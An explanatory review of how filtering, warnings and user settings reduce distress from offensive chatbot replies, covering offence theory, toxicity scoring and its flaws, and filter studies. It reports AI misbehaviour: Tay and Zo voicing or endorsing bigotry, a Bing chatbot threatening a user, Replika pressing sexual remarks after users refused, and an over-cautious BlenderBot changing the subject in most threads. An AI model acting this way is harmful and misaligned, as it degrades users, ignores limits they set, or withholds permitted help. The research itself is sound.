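# Filtering and Framing Offensive Chatbot Outputs: Which Interventions Reduce Harm to Users

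## What offensive outputs are and where designers can intervene

An offensive chatbot output is text that the user finds insulting, degrading, obscene or disturbing, whether or not they asked for it. It can be a malfunction, as when a shop's help bot swears at a customer, or exactly what the user wanted. Designers can respond in three broad ways. *Filtering* keeps content from reaching the user, either by training the model not to write it or by checking the text before display. *Framing* leaves the content available but changes what the user learns before, with or after it, for instance through a warning, an explanation or an apology. *User control* is a setting that lets the user decide what the system withholds, alters or shows.

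All three interventions can spare users distress, meaning the negative emotion a person reports or shows. A person can judge a text offensive without feeling distress, as when a linguist classifies a word as a slur. Much of the research on chatbots records only the judgement. No experiment appears to have randomly assigned users to all three interventions, using the same offensive outputs, and then measured distress, so any ranking of the three must rely on partial evidence.

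### Three cases

The best-known offensive outputs are those nobody requested. Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay in March 2016 and soon shut it down after it said, among other things, that feminists "should all burn in hell". *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) calls such unrequested output the instigator effect. Harm depends on the audience as much as on the words. In another of the paper's examples, a chatbot called Alana read out a newspaper article saying that Santa Claus was definitely dead, which is harmless to most adults but not to a six-year-old.

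A chatbot can also offend by agreeing with an offensive statement. When a tester told Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo replied "Heck women :(". Dinan and colleagues call this the yea-sayer effect and link it to ELIZA, an early chatbot that repeated users' own phrases back to them. The effect is hard to detect and measure because a reply such as "I agree with you!" is inoffensive on its own.

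Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, measured how often two older language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, agreed with offensive comments. They had each model write the next comment in 2,000 Reddit threads and paid crowd workers to label the results. Both models agreed with offensive comments almost twice as often as with inoffensive ones. The models had human examples to follow, since 42% of Reddit users' own replies to offensive comments agreed with them, against 13% of replies to safe comments. Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly ignore it, so the replies come from sympathisers. Their figures reflect what annotators judged offensive, not how anyone felt, and are weak evidence of how often current chatbots agree with offensive comments.

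The remaining case is offensive material that the user requested. For example, a novelist might ask for a villain's threats, or a teacher might ask what a slur means and why it hurts. Dinan and colleagues have no category for this, perhaps because they were writing about chit-chat bots rather than writing tools. Their third category, the impostor effect, is bad advice in dangerous situations, such as a voice assistant's muddled answer about drinking alcohol while taking an opioid painkiller.

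People can be upset by material they requested, as an anecdote about film illustrates. Feinberg (1980), in *The Idea of the Obscene*, observes that some people seek out sensations they would ordinarily find disagreeable, and recalls the New Yorkers who queued for hours in 1974 to see *The Exorcist*. Dozens of them vomited or fainted during the showings.

### Offence, harm and what makes offence serious

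The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard account of offence in *Offense to Others* (1985), part of a series on what the criminal law may forbid. He defines harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, and offence as a disliked state of mind, such as disgust, shock, embarrassment or affront. In *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, Simpson (2018) explains the difference by citing another legal philosopher, Douglas Husak, who remarks that people can be harmed without knowing it but can't be offended without feeling it. A chatbot that leaks a user's address may therefore harm someone who never finds out, while one that calls a user worthless causes offence only if the user feels offended.

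Feinberg argues that offence, though only a state of mind, matters to the law and to others because it works like a nuisance. It captures people's attention and makes them drop what they were doing to cope with it. He asks readers to imagine riding a bus to an appointment, unable to sensibly get off, while fellow passengers eat vomit, mutilate a corpse and perform sex acts. Most readers conclude that the law may step in, even though no one on the bus has suffered a setback to their interests.

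To decide whether the law may ban offensive conduct, Feinberg weighs the seriousness of the offence against the reasonableness of the conduct. Brubaker, a political scientist who reviewed the book in 1986, lists the factors on each side. Seriousness depends on the magnitude of the offence (how intense the reaction is, how long it lasts and how many people share it), how easily people can avoid it, and whether they exposed themselves to it voluntarily. Reasonableness depends on how important the conduct is to the person doing it, its social value, where it takes place, whether less offensive alternatives are available, and whether it is done out of spite.

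Unusual sensitivity also matters. In the earlier *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg holds that the law should prohibit only what is likely to offend almost everybody. The 1985 book keeps a version of this. People need not have good reasons for their disgust, but when their reasons are poor, the argument for prohibition depends on virtually everyone feeling it.

Feinberg was writing about crimes, so the following application to chatbots extends his work. The entries describe what each intervention could change, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

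| Factor | Filtering | Framing | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Removes the text or substitutes something milder | May soften the reaction, or sharpen it | Lets the user choose milder language |
| Duration | Prevents the reaction if the filter works | An apology or explanation afterwards may shorten it | Lets the user rule a subject out for the future |
| Extent | Cuts the number of people who see the text | Cuts it only if people heed the warning | Cuts it among those who use the setting |
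| Ease of avoidance | Spares the user the effort | A warning beforehand offers a way out; an apology afterwards does not | Lets the user avoid material in advance |
| Consent | Overrides it when one rule covers everyone | Asks for it case by case, if the user must click to continue | Records it in advance |
| Unusual sensitivity | Suits a typical user | Helps sensitive users who recognise themselves in the warning | Lets sensitive users set stricter limits |

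Chatbots differ most from the media Feinberg had in mind in how easily users can avoid offense. Feinberg had little sympathy for people offended by an obscenity on the radio, which he called a "mosquito bite", because they could switch off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* similarly advises readers to close a book that offends them. It concludes that the rules for a billboard advertising an erotic film should be stricter than the rules for the film, because passers-by cannot easily avoid the billboard. Likewise, a chatbot user who asks for a villain's threats has chosen to read them, but one who asks about a tax form and gets an insult has read it before they can close the window. The same sentence can therefore merit filtering in the second conversation but not in the first.

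Feinberg had to discount unusual sensitivities because a criminal prohibition binds everybody, and the most easily upset person would otherwise set the limits for all. That reason doesn't apply to a personal software setting, which binds only the person who chose it. Someone with an uncommon dread of descriptions of drowning therefore has a good claim to a setting that blocks them, though their claim to a general ban is weak.

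Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, argue that disliked feelings alone are not enough reason to consider restricting conduct, because offence requires a wrong as well as an affront. A stranger's garish orange tie may irritate people without the stranger having done anything wrong. An insult does count as offence, because people have a claim against demeaning treatment. Their argument relies heavily on the idea that punishment censures someone, which requires a wrongdoer. A company that withholds a paragraph punishes nobody, so a designer can take distress seriously without first settling whether a chatbot can wrong anyone. The objection still has some force when a user's complaint comes down to taste, which is a poor reason for withholding the same text from everyone else.

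### One reply, from training to display

A novelist might ask a chatbot for a scene in which a prison guard taunts a new inmate with ethnic insults. In *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, Stanley and Lettie (2024) divide the handling of such a request into six phases: input processing, intent matching, content generation, automated review, human review and presentation to the user.

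Filtering begins when the developer trains the model. The developer can leave offensive text out of the training data, though Dinan and colleagues report that models trained this way still produce toxic text in response to certain prompts. Further training on a small, carefully chosen set of examples can also limit toxic output. DialoGPT's developers removed threads containing offensive phrases from its training data, but Baheti and colleagues' annotators still found 179 of its 2,000 replies offensive. Only about 3% of those offensive replies contained profanity, compared with about 40% of GPT-3's.

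Designers can also filter at three points after the novelist sends the request. At input processing, software can check the message and trigger a refusal, a reply that declines and provides none of the requested content, before the model writes any of the scene. At intent matching, the system can route certain subjects to answers that staff wrote in advance, which suits a question about a refund policy better than a request for fiction. If the request gets through, the model writes the scene under standing instructions from the company, which may tell it to avoid slurs or avoid depicting violence.

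In automated review, a second program, called a classifier, scores the finished reply for offensiveness. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the reply and displays a stock message instead. The classifier has to consider the conversation as well as the reply, or it will pass Zo-style agreement. If the chatbot displays text as the model produces it, the user will have read the opening lines before the complete reply is checked. Human review could follow, but someone chatting late at night is unlikely to wait for an editor, and Stanley and Lettie allow for projects that can't support human reviewers.

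Framing intervenes when the output is shown to the user. The scene may appear under a content warning, a notice that it may be disturbing, or behind a blur that the novelist can remove. It may also come with a disclaimer, a caution attached to a reply that still attempts the task. An apology, or an explanation of how the model came to write the scene, comes later, after the user has already reacted.

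Designers can give users control at several points on this path. One setting might change the model's instructions, another might raise or lower the review threshold, and a third might turn the blurred cover on or off. Each setting adjusts a filter or frame that the designer built, so it can do no more than that filter or frame allows.

Stanley and Lettie compare the protective measures a designer can apply at each phase to slices of Swiss cheese, an image they borrow from accident research. Every slice has holes, and problems get through when the holes line up. They list 30 measures across the phases but don't show that these work. They matched a measure to a risk if published evidence supported the match or if they could explain between themselves why the measure should help. Their evidence on the risks is also weaker than it looks. They drew on 52 incidents from a public database of AI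 failures, including one in which a Bing chatbot threatened a user, and found that most reports of harm to users' well-being assumed the harm without firm evidence. Such reports establish that people saw the text, but not how distressed they were.

### Adding up the costs

The costs fall in different places, and a simple formula helps to keep them apart. It is a bookkeeping device devised for this comparison, not a result from the literature:

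expected harm per reply = g × s × v × d + w + b

Here g is the chance that the model writes offensive text, s is the chance that the system shows such text, v is the chance that the user reads it, and d is the distress it causes if read. The variable w is the distress that a warning itself causes, and b is the loss from withholding useful content; both are averages over all replies. "Harm" here has a looser meaning than Feinberg's and is closer to that of Dinan and colleagues, who count a user's feeling insulted as a short-term harm.

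Training, and refusals before the model writes, reduce how often it generates offensive text. A check before display reduces how much of that text reaches users. Both approaches can also block harmless text. A warning can reduce how many users read the offensive text, if people turn away, and may make it more or less harmful to those who do read it, but the warning itself burdens users. An apology comes after the user has read the text, so it can only affect how much harm the text does. User controls can change any of these effects, for one person at a time.

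It is fairly reasonable to put w on the same scale as d. Feinberg's list of offended states, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) reprints, includes anxiety alongside disgust and shock, so unease about a paragraph one hasn't yet read belongs in the same category as dislike of the paragraph. Putting b on that scale is harder, because someone has to decide how many unpleasant moments a lost page of a novel is worth, and measurement can't settle that.

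The formula also treats d as fixed over time, but d may change. Simpson argues that regulating offence can make people more disposed to take it, leaving a society with more offence than it started with. This is a conjecture about law, but if it also held for chatbots, heavy filtering or constant warnings would slowly raise d. The result is also an average, so it can be small even when a few users have a very bad experience.

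Suppose, with all numbers invented for illustration, that g is 0.02, s is 1, v is 0.9 and d is 10 points. With no intervention, expected harm is 0.02 × 1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.18 points per reply. A filter that stops four in five offensive replies lowers s to 0.2. If it also blocks one acceptable reply in a hundred, and each blocked reply adds 5 points, b is 0.05 and the total is 0.036 + 0.05 = 0.086. A warning that appears on three replies in a hundred and adds 1 point each time makes w 0.03. If it leads a third of readers to turn away, v falls to 0.6, and if it also lowers d to 9, the total is 0.108 + 0.03 = 0.138, which is lower than with no intervention but higher than with the filter.

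Suppose three in ten of the novelist's replies contain offensive text, because the novelist keeps asking for it, and reading it does only 1 point of harm. Without a filter, the expected harm is 0.3 × 1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.27. The filter cuts the harm from reading offensive text to 0.054, but it also withholds 24 wanted replies in every hundred. At 5 points each, b comes to 1.2, even before counting the acceptable replies the filter blocks by mistake. The filter therefore more than quadruples expected harm for the novelist, although it halved it for the ordinary user. If a setting let the novelist alone switch the filter off, and the novelist found it, the novelist's expected harm would return to 0.27 and the ordinary user's would stay at 0.086.

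## How offensiveness and distress are measured

Researchers can score a text by how likely people are to judge it offensive, or they can measure how someone feels and acts after reading it. In the formula for expected harm, text scores help to estimate how often a model writes offensive text (g) and how often the system shows it (s). Researchers can't use these scores to estimate the distress that the text causes when read (d) or the distress that a warning causes (w). For example, a content warning can make someone uneasy but scores near zero because it contains no insults. The novelist may be delighted with the villain's threats they requested, even though those threats score high.

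### From ratings to a toxicity score

Toxicity scores are based on the judgments of people paid to read comments. One widely used collection, Civil Comments, contains about 1.8 million comments from news sites, each of which raters labelled very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. A comment's score is the share of its raters who labelled it toxic or very toxic (*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, 2023). *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) cites the comment "Who would read a book by a woman", which scored 0.83, and a question about why someone had assumed that the nurses in a story were women, which scored 0.

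Yue and Vance (2026) report in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that two thirds of the comments had only four raters, so most scores can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Ratings of "toxic" and "very toxic" count the same, so the score measures the share of raters who objected, not how strongly they objected. A mildly rude remark that every rater notices can therefore score higher than a vicious one whose coded wording only a few understand.

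A classifier then learns to predict the score of new text. The best known is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, to which other companies' software sends text and from which it receives a number between 0 and 1. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, trained a version of it on 38 million human-labelled records, most of them in English. During training they minimised a standard penalty called cross-entropy:

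loss = −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

The classifier's loss is smallest when its output equals the share of raters who called a text toxic, so the output is a forecast of how a panel of raters would vote.

It is less clear what the panel votes on. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave a discussion. This definition combines a judgement about the text with a prediction about behaviour. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that raters could label a comment toxic if it met only one of these conditions. The prediction is also doubtful. In one experiment they cite, people spent less time on their social media feeds after researchers removed toxic posts, so toxic text evidently keeps some readers there even if it drives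 others away.

It is also unclear what a score of 0.8 means. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the post that launched Perspective, described scores as a measure of similarity to comments that people had called toxic. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that eight in ten people would perceive it as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this interpretation because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. On such a dataset, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only 8% of the texts in a real conversation are toxic, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 8/92, and the probability drops to about 26%.

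These faults affect research on chatbots because 61 of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed used Perspective to evaluate language models. The service scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so it can miss toxic content later in a long reply. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. A published toxicity ranking of 37 models also changed, even though the models were the same.

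Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, and Jigsaw stopped taking new users in February.

### Language models as labellers

Large language models are the obvious replacement, since they can apply a written definition to millions of texts at little cost. Yue and Vance tested seven of them on Civil Comments by asking the same question the human raters had answered. In their main comparison of 1.25 million comments, the human raters labeled 7.6% toxic by majority vote, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, labeled 22% toxic.

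Many of the extra flags came from the word "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these groups. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Yue and Vance rewrote comments to test whether the pronoun itself was responsible. In a sample of harmless replies from deep in comment threads, changing "you" to "they" cut Haiku's flags from 28.4% to 19.5%. All seven models flagged comments containing "you" too often.

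Bias in a model's labels can create a false trend. Haiku tended to mistake addressing someone for toxicity, and people address each other more as an argument goes on. Its labels therefore showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels showed it falling slightly. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't in itself toxic made the false trend worse.

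The usual check on a labeller would not have caught this. Researchers compare its labels with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each rater calls 10% of comments toxic, they will agree on 82% by chance, so agreeing on 90% gives a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. Yue and Vance proved that even with a kappa of 0.9, a labeller's results could show anything from a clear fall in toxicity to a clear rise, depending on which few comments it mislabelled. They recommend having people label a random sample, chosen with known probabilities, and using those labels to correct the model's. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out the false trend in Haiku's labels.

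In a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless messages address the other party anyway, containing a "you" did not make a message more likely to be falsely flagged by Haiku. But Haiku did flag messages with three or more words like "you" more often than messages with none. Anyone comparing a chatty companion with a drier assistant should therefore check a sample by hand before trusting a model's labels.

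### Offence that depends on the previous message

Most raters and classifiers see a text on its own, but the surrounding conversation can change what a reply means. Yue and Vance used a set of 9,903 news-site replies that two groups of raters had labelled. Raters who saw only the replies called 7.2% of them toxic, compared with 1.2% for raters who also saw the comment each reply answered, presumably because that comment showed many sharp-sounding replies to be innocent.

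Context can also make an inoffensively worded reply offensive. In the yea-sayer effect, for example, a chatbot agrees with an offensive message. Baheti and colleagues built ToxiChat, a dataset of Reddit threads and chatbot replies, and had five workers label each message for offensiveness and for whether it agreed with each earlier message. Of the Reddit users' replies that agreed with an offensive comment, 90.7% were labelled offensive. Most of the offensive chatbot replies were insulting in their own right, but a noticeable minority were offensive only because they agreed with an offensive message.

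Baheti and colleagues also trained classifiers on these labels and measured their performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a classifier finds most of the relevant cases and raises few false flags. The best classifier scored 0.71 for offensiveness, but none scored above 0.4 for detecting agreement across all pairs of messages in a thread. These were 2021 models, and current ones may well do better.

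Human raters also had trouble agreeing on what was offensive. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that handles larger panels), was 0.45 for people's messages and 0.32 for chatbots' replies. Baheti and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on chatbots' replies to incoherence, since about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies made no sense in context. Modern chatbots are far more coherent, so the gap may have closed.

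### Whose offence the label records

Raters disagree even when they see the same text in the same context, partly according to the groups they belong to. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) collected 2,310 YouTube comments on American cable news videos, including 600 that mentioned abortion and 600 that mentioned guns. About 20 people rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Raters answered for themselves and then guessed how supporters of the other parties would react, which the researchers call vicarious offence. The table gives kappa for some of the comparisons.

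| Comparison | General politics | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans, own offence | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and Independents, own offence | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans, own offence | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Democrats' guesses about Republicans, against Republicans' answers | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Republicans' guesses about Democrats, against Democrats' answers | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
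| Independents' guesses about Democrats, against Democrats' answers | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Republicans' and Independents' guesses about Democrats, against each other | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

On abortion, Republicans and Independents agreed fairly well with each other about what would offend Democrats (0.57), but neither group predicted Democrats' answers better than chance. Designers could likewise agree about what upsets a group of users and still be wrong.

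No two groups agreed at all on the gun comments, not even Democrats and Independents, who agreed most on general politics. Strong feelings about guns might explain this, but so could careless labelling, or a set of comments so lopsided that kappa was a poor measure of agreement. The researchers also chose roughly equal numbers of comments on which nine classifiers were unanimous and on which they were split, so the figures don't describe ordinary YouTube comments, let alone chatbot replies.

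Raters often found a comment offensive without wanting it removed. Democrats and Republicans each wanted only 23% of the general comments they found offensive kept off social media, and Independents wanted 17% kept off. Counting offensive texts therefore greatly overstates the demand for filtering, at least on a public platform. People may be stricter about a chatbot that is talking to them.

Ratings of offensiveness depend much more on the individual than on the country. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, all fluent in English, and had each rate 40 online comments on a five-point scale. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the group of East and South-East Asian countries that includes China (0.80 each). Of 28 pairs of regions, 25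 differed by more than chance would explain. But differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for differences between countries and 0.7% for differences between regions.

Davani and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire on six moral values. Two of these, Care (a concern with preventing physical and emotional harm) and Purity (a concern with contamination and degradation), helped explain the regional differences. Participants who scored one point above their country's average on Care, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For Purity, the difference was 0.05 points. Both effects are small, so a designer who knew a user's country and moral values would still have little idea what offends that user.

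Toxicity ratings also depend partly on personal experience. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had been harassed were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

A majority label doesn't record who objected or how strongly. Suppose ten people rate a joke about wheelchair users, and the three who use wheelchairs call it very toxic while the other seven see no problem. The score is 0.3 and the majority label is "not toxic". Both would be the same if three people with nothing in common had found the joke slightly rude. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would block both kinds of joke, because they have the same score.

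The panel often won't include anyone affected. If a text offends only a group that makes up a tenth of the raters, a panel of four has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of including none of them. Publishing every rating, along with some information about who gave it, would help. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes a dataset that does the first, with 382,500 individual ratings of 25,500 comments.

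### Asking people how they feel

Researchers can measure distress directly by asking people to fill in standard psychological questionnaires, which suit chatbot experiments as well as any others. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule lists ten pleasant and ten unpleasant feelings, such as "nervous" and "ashamed", and people rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they feel each. The unpleasant items add up to a score between 10 and 50. The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory includes twenty statements about how someone feels right now, which produce a score between 20 and 80. To detect anticipatory anxiety, researchers can use it between showing a warning and showing the content.

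One reading means little on its own, because some people arrive in a bad mood. Researchers therefore assign people at random to see the offensive output or a harmless one, and compare how much each group changes:

effect = (after − before, offensive output) − (after − before, harmless output)

If negative feeling rises from 14 to 19 in the first group and from 14 to 15 in the second, the output added 4 points.

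The choice of scale can hide an effect. Disgust is central to Feinberg's account of offence, but it isn't among the ten unpleasant feelings on the standard Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), so a revolted reader might score low. Asking a single question about how disturbing a reply was avoids that problem and takes seconds to answer. But the answers are ambiguous, since people may call a reply disturbing because they think it would disturb others (vicarious offence).

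Studies also underestimate distress when upset participants drop out. Suppose 90 participants feel 1 point of distress and 10 feel 8 points, for an average of 1.7. If five of the upset participants leave before the questionnaire, the average among those who remain falls to about 1.4. Ethics committees also limit what researchers may show, so experiments provide the most evidence about moderately unpleasant text and the least about the worst.

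### Watching what people do

Companies usually have records of user behaviour rather than questionnaire answers. These records show when a user leaves, reports a reply or asks for a different one. They are cheap to collect, cover real conversations and don't depend on people describing their feelings accurately.

Perspective's definition refers to people leaving, but leaving is a poor sign of distress. Users also leave when they have what they need, such as a good answer about a tax form. Someone who is attached to a companion chatbot may stay even when its treatment of them is upsetting, and the social media experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite suggests that offensive material can keep people reading.

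A user's report is a clearer signal, but reporting takes effort, and people who expect nothing to happen won't bother. Reports therefore undercount distress, and the undercount may grow as users lose faith in the company. Asking for another reply, or choosing between two, shows only a preference. The user may have found the rejected reply insulting, dull or wrong, and may have disliked both.

### Complaints from the field

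Public complaints include the user's reasons. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) studied reviews of Replika, a companion chatbot with more than 10 million registered users. They collected 154,315 English-language reviews from Google's app store, posted from 2017 to 2023, and used software to pick out 35,105 negative ones of moderate length. They then used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to look for complaints of unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. The researchers read the 1,040 reviews it flagged, rejected 240 as mistakes and analysed the remaining 800.

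In 177 of the reviews, users described a chatbot that persisted after they objected, sometimes after they had said "no" several times. Another 106 complained that it had sent or asked for intimate photos, and 93 said it had started sexual conversations to sell a subscription. Reviewers said they felt uncomfortable, disgusted and watched, and 21 said they were minors.

In 85 reviews, users reported that Replika's controls had failed and that the chatbot continued its unwanted remarks after they downvoted its messages or told it to stop. One user had set the relationship type to "brother" to prevent flirting, but this had no effect. These accounts show that people experienced the remarks as a violation of limits they had already set, which a toxicity score could not show. A flirtatious sentence that might pass unnoticed in the "romantic partner" mode was offensive here because of who received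 it and what they had asked for.

The reviews can't show how common the problem was. The 800 complaints amount to about 2% of the negative reviews examined, but few users write reviews, and the angriest users may be the most likely to write them. Other errors lower the figure. Namvarpour and colleagues removed reviews longer than 68 tokens (words or pieces of words) to save money, and these probably included the most detailed accounts. They also checked the reviews that GPT-3.5 had flagged but not the 34,000 or so it hadn't, so nobody knows how many complaints it missed.

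Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. Complaints peaked at just under 3% of monthly reviews in December 2022, when Replika's developers introduced erotic selfies from male avatars. Italy's data protection agency later barred the company from using Italians' personal data, the developers restricted erotic role-play, and complaints fell sharply. The restriction may have caused the drop, but the count includes only people who objected to sexual content, so it can't show whether a filter upset users who wanted that content. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research on users who became distressed when a companion chatbot's behaviour changed.

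### Delayed and accumulated distress

All of these measures work best for a single reply and an immediate reaction. Suppose a companion chatbot makes one suggestive remark a day, and a classifier scores each one 0.2. If the threshold is 0.5, the classifier flags none of the thirty remarks in a month. A questionnaire after any one remark might detect slight irritation. A user who has asked the chatbot to stop twenty times may be far more upset than thirty slight irritations would suggest, or may have stopped noticing the remarks, and adding up separate readings can't distinguish these cases.

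Distress can also begin after an experiment has ended. Someone may laugh off a chatbot's remark about their weight but brood on it that night. Namvarpour and colleagues review research linking harassment by people to later anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress. It is unknown whether a chatbot's remarks can have similar effects, and app reviews can't show this because each one records only what a person chose to write on one day. To find out, researchers would need to question the same users repeatedly over weeks or months, including those who had stopped using the chatbot.

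## How filters work and what they catch and miss

Filters can remove most of a chatbot's offensive text, but the amount removed doesn't measure how much distress they prevent. They miss some offensive replies, which keeps s (the chance that the system shows offensive text) above zero. They also block some acceptable text (false positives), which adds to b (the loss from withholding useful content).

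### Lists of banned words

The simplest filter is a blocklist. Software searches a finished text for each word on the list and discards the text if it finds one. Darius Kazemi, who builds automated Twitter accounts, wrote a blocklist called WordFilter to stop such accounts from posting hate speech by accident. *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* (Veale, 2024) describes a list of about seventy entries, which include ethnic slurs, coarse sexual terms and milder words such as "idiot" and "crazy". WordFilter searches inside longer words, so it catches insulting compounds that aren't on the list. For the same reason, it also blocks "snigger", "homology" and "Scunthorpe", the name of an English town.

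WordFilter still passes some sentences that apply a vulgar word to a whole ethnic group, because Kazemi left ordinary swearing off the list. But a longer list can block harmless messages. In 2016 Coca-Cola invited customers to write captions for animated pictures and screened the captions with a long blocklist. When the writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the app, it rejected "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". Few of the banned words were offensive alone, but people could have used many of them in racist or anti-corporate messages.

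Designers can also apply a blocklist while the model is writing, which forces it to use other words. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tested this on BlenderBot, an early Facebook chatbot, in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. Without a blocklist, a classifier flagged 10.0% of BlenderBot's replies to Reddit threads. One list reduced this to 9.1% and another to 7.9%. The listed words had disappeared completely, but the chatbot was still composing offensive replies from permitted words. A blocklist can keep a shop's help bot from swearing, but it won't stop a chatbot from agreeing that women exaggerate their problems, and it will block an answer that explains what a slur means.

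### Changing what the model learns

Data curation removes offensive text before the model learns from it. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in small models trained on Reddit conversations. With no curation, a classifier flagged 15.9% of the model's replies. Removing each exchange that contained a flagged message cut this to 5.8%. Removing everything by users who often posted flagged messages cut it only to 11.1%, even though this discarded 70% of the training data, compared with 30% for the first method. Much of the offensive language evidently came from people who were usually civil.

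Removing insults from a model's training data also removes examples of good responses to them. Xu and colleagues note that their models often copied the user's words, so a model with no experience of abuse might repeat it. Bots can also combine inoffensive text into something offensive. Another of Kazemi's bots made jokes by swapping names between newspaper headlines. Veale explains that when the bot put Bruce Willis into a headline praising a woman's red-carpet dress, the result could read as mockery of transgender people. Kazemi stopped the bot from swapping men's names with women's.

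Safety training keeps offensive messages in the training data and teaches the model how to respond to them. Xu and colleagues used a classifier to find training examples in which either the message or the reply was offensive, and replaced the reply with a change of subject. In one example, the original reply to "I hate everyone" expressed more hatred, and the new reply proposed talking about Party City, a chain of shops. After this training, BlenderBot no longer needed the classifier. When a tester wrote that women belong in the home, the original BlenderBot answered "They sure do", while the retrained one suggested discussing Piccadilly Circus.

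It was hard to control how often the chatbot changed the subject. One version, which had safety training from the start, was far too cautious on Reddit, where it changed the subject in 97.2% of threads although the classifier flagged only 16.5% of people's own replies. In polite small talk, it changed the subject 0.4% of the time. But it was not cautious enough when testers deliberately provoked it, and people judged only 68.3% of its replies acceptable.

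Developers later adopted a more flexible method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's preferred responses to a wide range of prompts and use them to train a reward function, a program that scores new replies. Further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. As Veale points out, this makes offensive text less likely, but the model can still write it. The reward function also reflects the tastes of the people who supplied the feedback. If they disliked all profanity, the model will avoid it even with a user who swears cheerfully.

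### Checking each reply

Training doesn't remove all risk of offensive replies, so many systems also run a classifier on each reply before showing it to the user. If the classifier flags a reply, the system can show a stock message instead, generate another reply (resampling) or have the flagged reply reworded.

A classifier works best when its training data resembles the conversations it will check. Xu and colleagues paid crowd workers to provoke chatbots into offensive replies and label the results, collecting 5,784 conversations. On a held-out set of these conversations, classifiers trained only on people's messages had an F1 score of about 0.61, while one also trained on the chatbot conversations reached 0.81. A version given only the latest message still reached 0.78, so training on the chatbot conversations helped more than context did.

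The researchers then tested complete systems on 180 conversations in which someone was provoking a chatbot, and three people judged each reply. They also checked whether filtering made BlenderBot duller by showing crowd workers pairs of ordinary conversations and asking which chatbot they would rather talk to at length.

| BlenderBot with | Acceptable replies when provoked | Changes of subject in ordinary chat | Share preferring it to the unfiltered version |
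|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55.0% | – | – |
| Safety training only | 75.6% | 0.0% | 46% |
| An older classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% | 55% |
| A new classifier trained on people's messages | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| A classifier also trained on provoked chatbots | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
| A classifier for sensitive topics | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |
| The last two combined | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |

The classifier trained on provoked chatbots removed most of the offensive replies and rarely interrupted ordinary conversation. Raters thought most people would object to 12.2% of the unfiltered chatbot's replies, compared with 0.6% of this system's. The only filter people clearly liked less was the one that avoided sensitive topics such as politics, religion and medical advice. The replacement text also mattered. In a separate comparison, a safety-trained version that gave a bland stock apology lost to the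 original 40% to 60%, and the gap was smaller for the version that changed the subject.

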